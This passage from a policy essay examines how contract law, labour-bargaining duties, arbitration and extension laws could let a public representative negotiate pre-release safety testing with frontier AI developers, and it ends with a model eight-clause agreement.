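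Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, would give existing communities, such as tribal governments and tenant councils, the right to consent to or refuse AI that performs public functions within their own domains. This is attractive for a tool that helps decide who gets a flat in a particular building, but much harder to apply to a model that anyone can use anywhere. Giving every community a veto over the model's release would let the most cautious one decide for all of them, yet their consent would mean little if none had a veto.

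A legislature could instead appoint a public representative, or choose a panel of citizens by lot, and limit the mandate to a few catastrophic risks. The limit matters because people disagree about which AI risks are acceptable. For example, a patient waiting for a new drug may accept risks that a healthy person would not. If the mandate covered every such conflict, an unelected representative would be doing a legislature's job.

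### Enforcement by people who didn't sign

Ordinary contract law can give rights to outsiders. In England, a 1999 statute lets someone who isn't a party enforce a term if the contract says so, or if the term is meant to benefit them, unless it appears that the parties didn't intend them to be able to enforce it. The contract must identify the person by name, class or description, but the person need not exist when the parties sign, so a testing agreement could give rights to people not yet born.

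American courts also enforce promises intended to benefit a third party, but the wording can defeat a claim. In *Doe v. Wal-Mart* (2009), workers at Walmart's foreign suppliers argued that the company had promised to monitor their working conditions. The supply contracts said Walmart could inspect the factories. A federal appeals court held that this gave the company a right to inspect but did not require it to, so the workers had no promise to enforce. An AI agreement that says the developer "may" invite outside testers would likewise give the public no promise of testing to enforce.

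Even a clear right has limited use if the only remedy is money after a disaster. The arbitration over Politico's AI products took 15 months, so a useful agreement would keep the model off the market until the arbitrator decided, and would set a short deadline for the decision. The Bangladesh Accord shows that unions can take global companies to binding arbitration. Courts in more than 170 countries enforce foreign awards under a 1958 treaty. Some of these countries apply the treaty only to commercial disputes, so the contract should say that it is commercial.

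Outsiders can't bring a case over a breach they don't know about. Union representatives can notice breaches because they usually work beside the people they protect, but outsiders don't work inside a frontier developer. They would need inspectors with access to the model, the test records and the staff who ran the tests. A contract can grant that access, but a statute could also protect inspectors from trade secret lawsuits when they report a danger, and punish a company that shows them a different model from the one it releases.

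### A duty to negotiate and to disclose

American labour law requires employers to bargain with a certified union in good faith, though neither side has to make a concession. In 1956, the Supreme Court held that this duty may require an employer that says it can't afford a pay rise to give the union evidence of this. By analogy, a developer that told a public representative it couldn't afford another month of testing would have to show its costs.

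Employers' duty to bargain generally covers pay, hours and working conditions, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1981 that it didn't cover a decision to close part of a business purely for economic reasons. An AI developer could argue that releasing a model is a similar decision about the direction of the company. If that argument succeeded, even a union of the developer's own researchers couldn't force it to negotiate over a release.

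Germany has dealt with part of the problem of expertise. Since 2021, its law has treated hiring an outside expert as necessary when a works council has to assess AI to do its job, and the employer pays. A public representative would need the same right, since testing a frontier model can be expensive.

Australia and Canada have both recently tried requiring technology companies to negotiate with news publishers. Australia's 2021 law lets the government designate a platform, which must then bargain with publishers. If they can't agree on payment, each side makes a final offer and arbitrators choose one, so an extreme offer is likely to lose. Google and Facebook signed deals with publishers before the government had designated either company. But Facebook's owner, Meta, blocked news in Canada after a similar law passed there in 2023, and in 2024 it said it wouldn't renew its Australian deals.

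Meta could avoid a duty to negotiate by giving up news because it could manage without it. A duty to negotiate over safety would work better if a developer had to give up something more valuable to avoid it, such as selling its model in the United States or the EU. A small country would have less leverage, since developers might release their models elsewhere.

### Developers that stay out

A law like Norway's could extend a testing agreement to developers that never signed it. In the United States, a public agency would probably have to decide whether to extend it. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let producers of more than two-thirds of the coal agree on wages and hours with a majority of miners and impose them on the rest of the industry. The Court objected to giving private parties power over their competitors. Four years later it upheld a revised coal law under which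 industry boards proposed prices and a government commission set them.

The agency would also need a test for when to extend an agreement to developers that haven't signed it. Norway looks for evidence that foreign workers get worse terms. For AI, the agency might look for evidence that developers outside the agreement are releasing comparably dangerous models with less testing. This would be more useful than requiring signatures from most of the industry, because a single careless outsider can be the main danger.

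Foreign developers are harder to reach. A government can apply the extended terms to any company that sells a model in its territory, as the EU does with the AI Act. It can also forbid local cloud companies to host a model that hasn't passed the tests. These measures give foreign companies that want customers there a good reason to comply, but they do little about a developer that publishes its model weights abroad.

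### Four proposals

In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) propose something close to a union for people who produce information. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero. Under the proposal, journalists, researchers and artists would license their work through trusted intermediaries, which could negotiate over pay, reporting and limits on how developers use the resulting systems. Vincent, Prewitt and Li ask governments for safe harbours from antitrust law.

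This proposal gives affected parties a direct role, and limits on use could in principle cover safety. But each producer would be tempted to sell separately while the others held out. Producers also need a way to stop developers from taking their work without permission, and the Danish publishers' experience suggests that uniting isn't enough without that. Vincent and colleagues think developers' political power will weaken conventional regulation, but it could also weaken the laws their own proposal needs.

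Sector councils would help workers who have no union. Ramamurti, in *Empowering American Workers in the Age of AI*, notes that only 6 percent of private-sector workers in the United States are unionised, and suggests councils for industries such as programming and finance. The model is California's Fast Food Council. Restaurant companies had gathered signatures for a referendum against an earlier law, but in 2023 they dropped the referendum as part of a deal that included a $20 minimum wage at large chains and the council, which has power to raise that wage within limits.

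Of the council's nine voting members, four come from the industry, four represent workers and one is from the public. The council can set pay, but for most other working conditions it proposes rules for state agencies to consider. An AI council like this would give workers a real say in how employers use AI. It wouldn't reach the training or release of models unless legislators put developers on it and gave the public more than one seat.

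Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a bargain between developers and the state. The government would authorise several competing private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Joining would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing their models. Ball adds that the private bodies could pass safety information between developers without the antitrust risk of direct talks.

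Affected parties don't negotiate in this scheme, but they pay for part of it. A developer that expected misuse claims to cost $50 million a year would accept certification costing up to about that much, and people injured by its customers would lose most of the $50 million. They might still be better off if certification prevented enough injuries. These claims may be hard to win, in which case victims would lose little, but developers would have little reason to join.

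Unlike Ball's scheme, Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets would be compulsory. Each developer would have to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator, and the government would revoke the licences of regulators that failed to achieve the outcomes it set. The public would take part only through the government that chooses those outcomes. Developers would prefer a lenient regulator, so the scheme depends on the government noticing poor results. That is feasible for frequent harms such as fraud. For catastrophes, the government would have to judge regulators by their testing and near misses, because it can't wait for one to happen.

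### A model agreement on pre-release testing

Suppose several frontier developers negotiate with a Public Safety Representative, an office that a legislature has created to bargain over catastrophic risks. A short agreement might look like this:

| Clause | Legal support it needs |
|---|---|
| **1. Parties.** The Representative signs for the public. | A statute that creates the office, defines its mandate, funds it and keeps it independent of developers |
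| **2. Testing.** Before releasing a model above an agreed size, a developer pays for tests by a laboratory that the Representative chooses. | Contract law, plus protection for testers who report a danger |
| **3. Disclosure.** The developer gives the Representative the full results 30 days before release. | A duty to disclose during negotiations as well as afterwards, and penalties for false information |
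| **4. Standstill.** If a model fails, no signatory releases it or a comparable model until it passes a new test. | An exemption from competition law |
| **5. Disputes.** The Representative or any public health authority can start arbitration. The arbitrator rules within 14 days, and the model stays unreleased until then. | Third-party contract rights, and courts that will enforce interim orders |
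| **6. Penalty.** A developer that breaks clause 4 pays 3 percent of its yearly revenue. | A statute that allows penalties larger than the provable loss |
| **7. Outsiders.** The parties may ask an agency to apply clauses 2 to 6 to every developer selling in the country. | An extension law, with the decision left to the agency |
| **8. Renewal.** The parties renegotiate every two years. | A duty to bargain, and default rules if they fail to agree |

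One developer could sign clauses 2 and 3 with a non-profit today. Under English and American law, the non-profit would normally have to give something in return, such as a promise to keep sensitive results confidential. Clause 5 could also work under existing law in many places, provided the contract named the public health authorities as beneficiaries.

A large penalty under clause 6 could be hard to enforce, because American courts generally refuse to enforce a contractual penalty that is out of proportion to the likely loss. A release that broke the agreement but hurt nobody might cause no loss that a court could measure. A token sum would be easier to enforce, but the developer could treat it as a fee for releasing early.

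Clause 4 would probably be the hardest to negotiate. A developer whose model had passed might have to wait because a rival's comparable model had failed, so the parties would need to define "comparable" narrowly and let a developer show that its safeguards are better. They would also need a quick retest, or a company could gain from a long delay that kept its competitors' products off the market. Legislators could reduce that risk by making the exemption from competition law expire after, say, 60 days unless the agency found that the danger remained.
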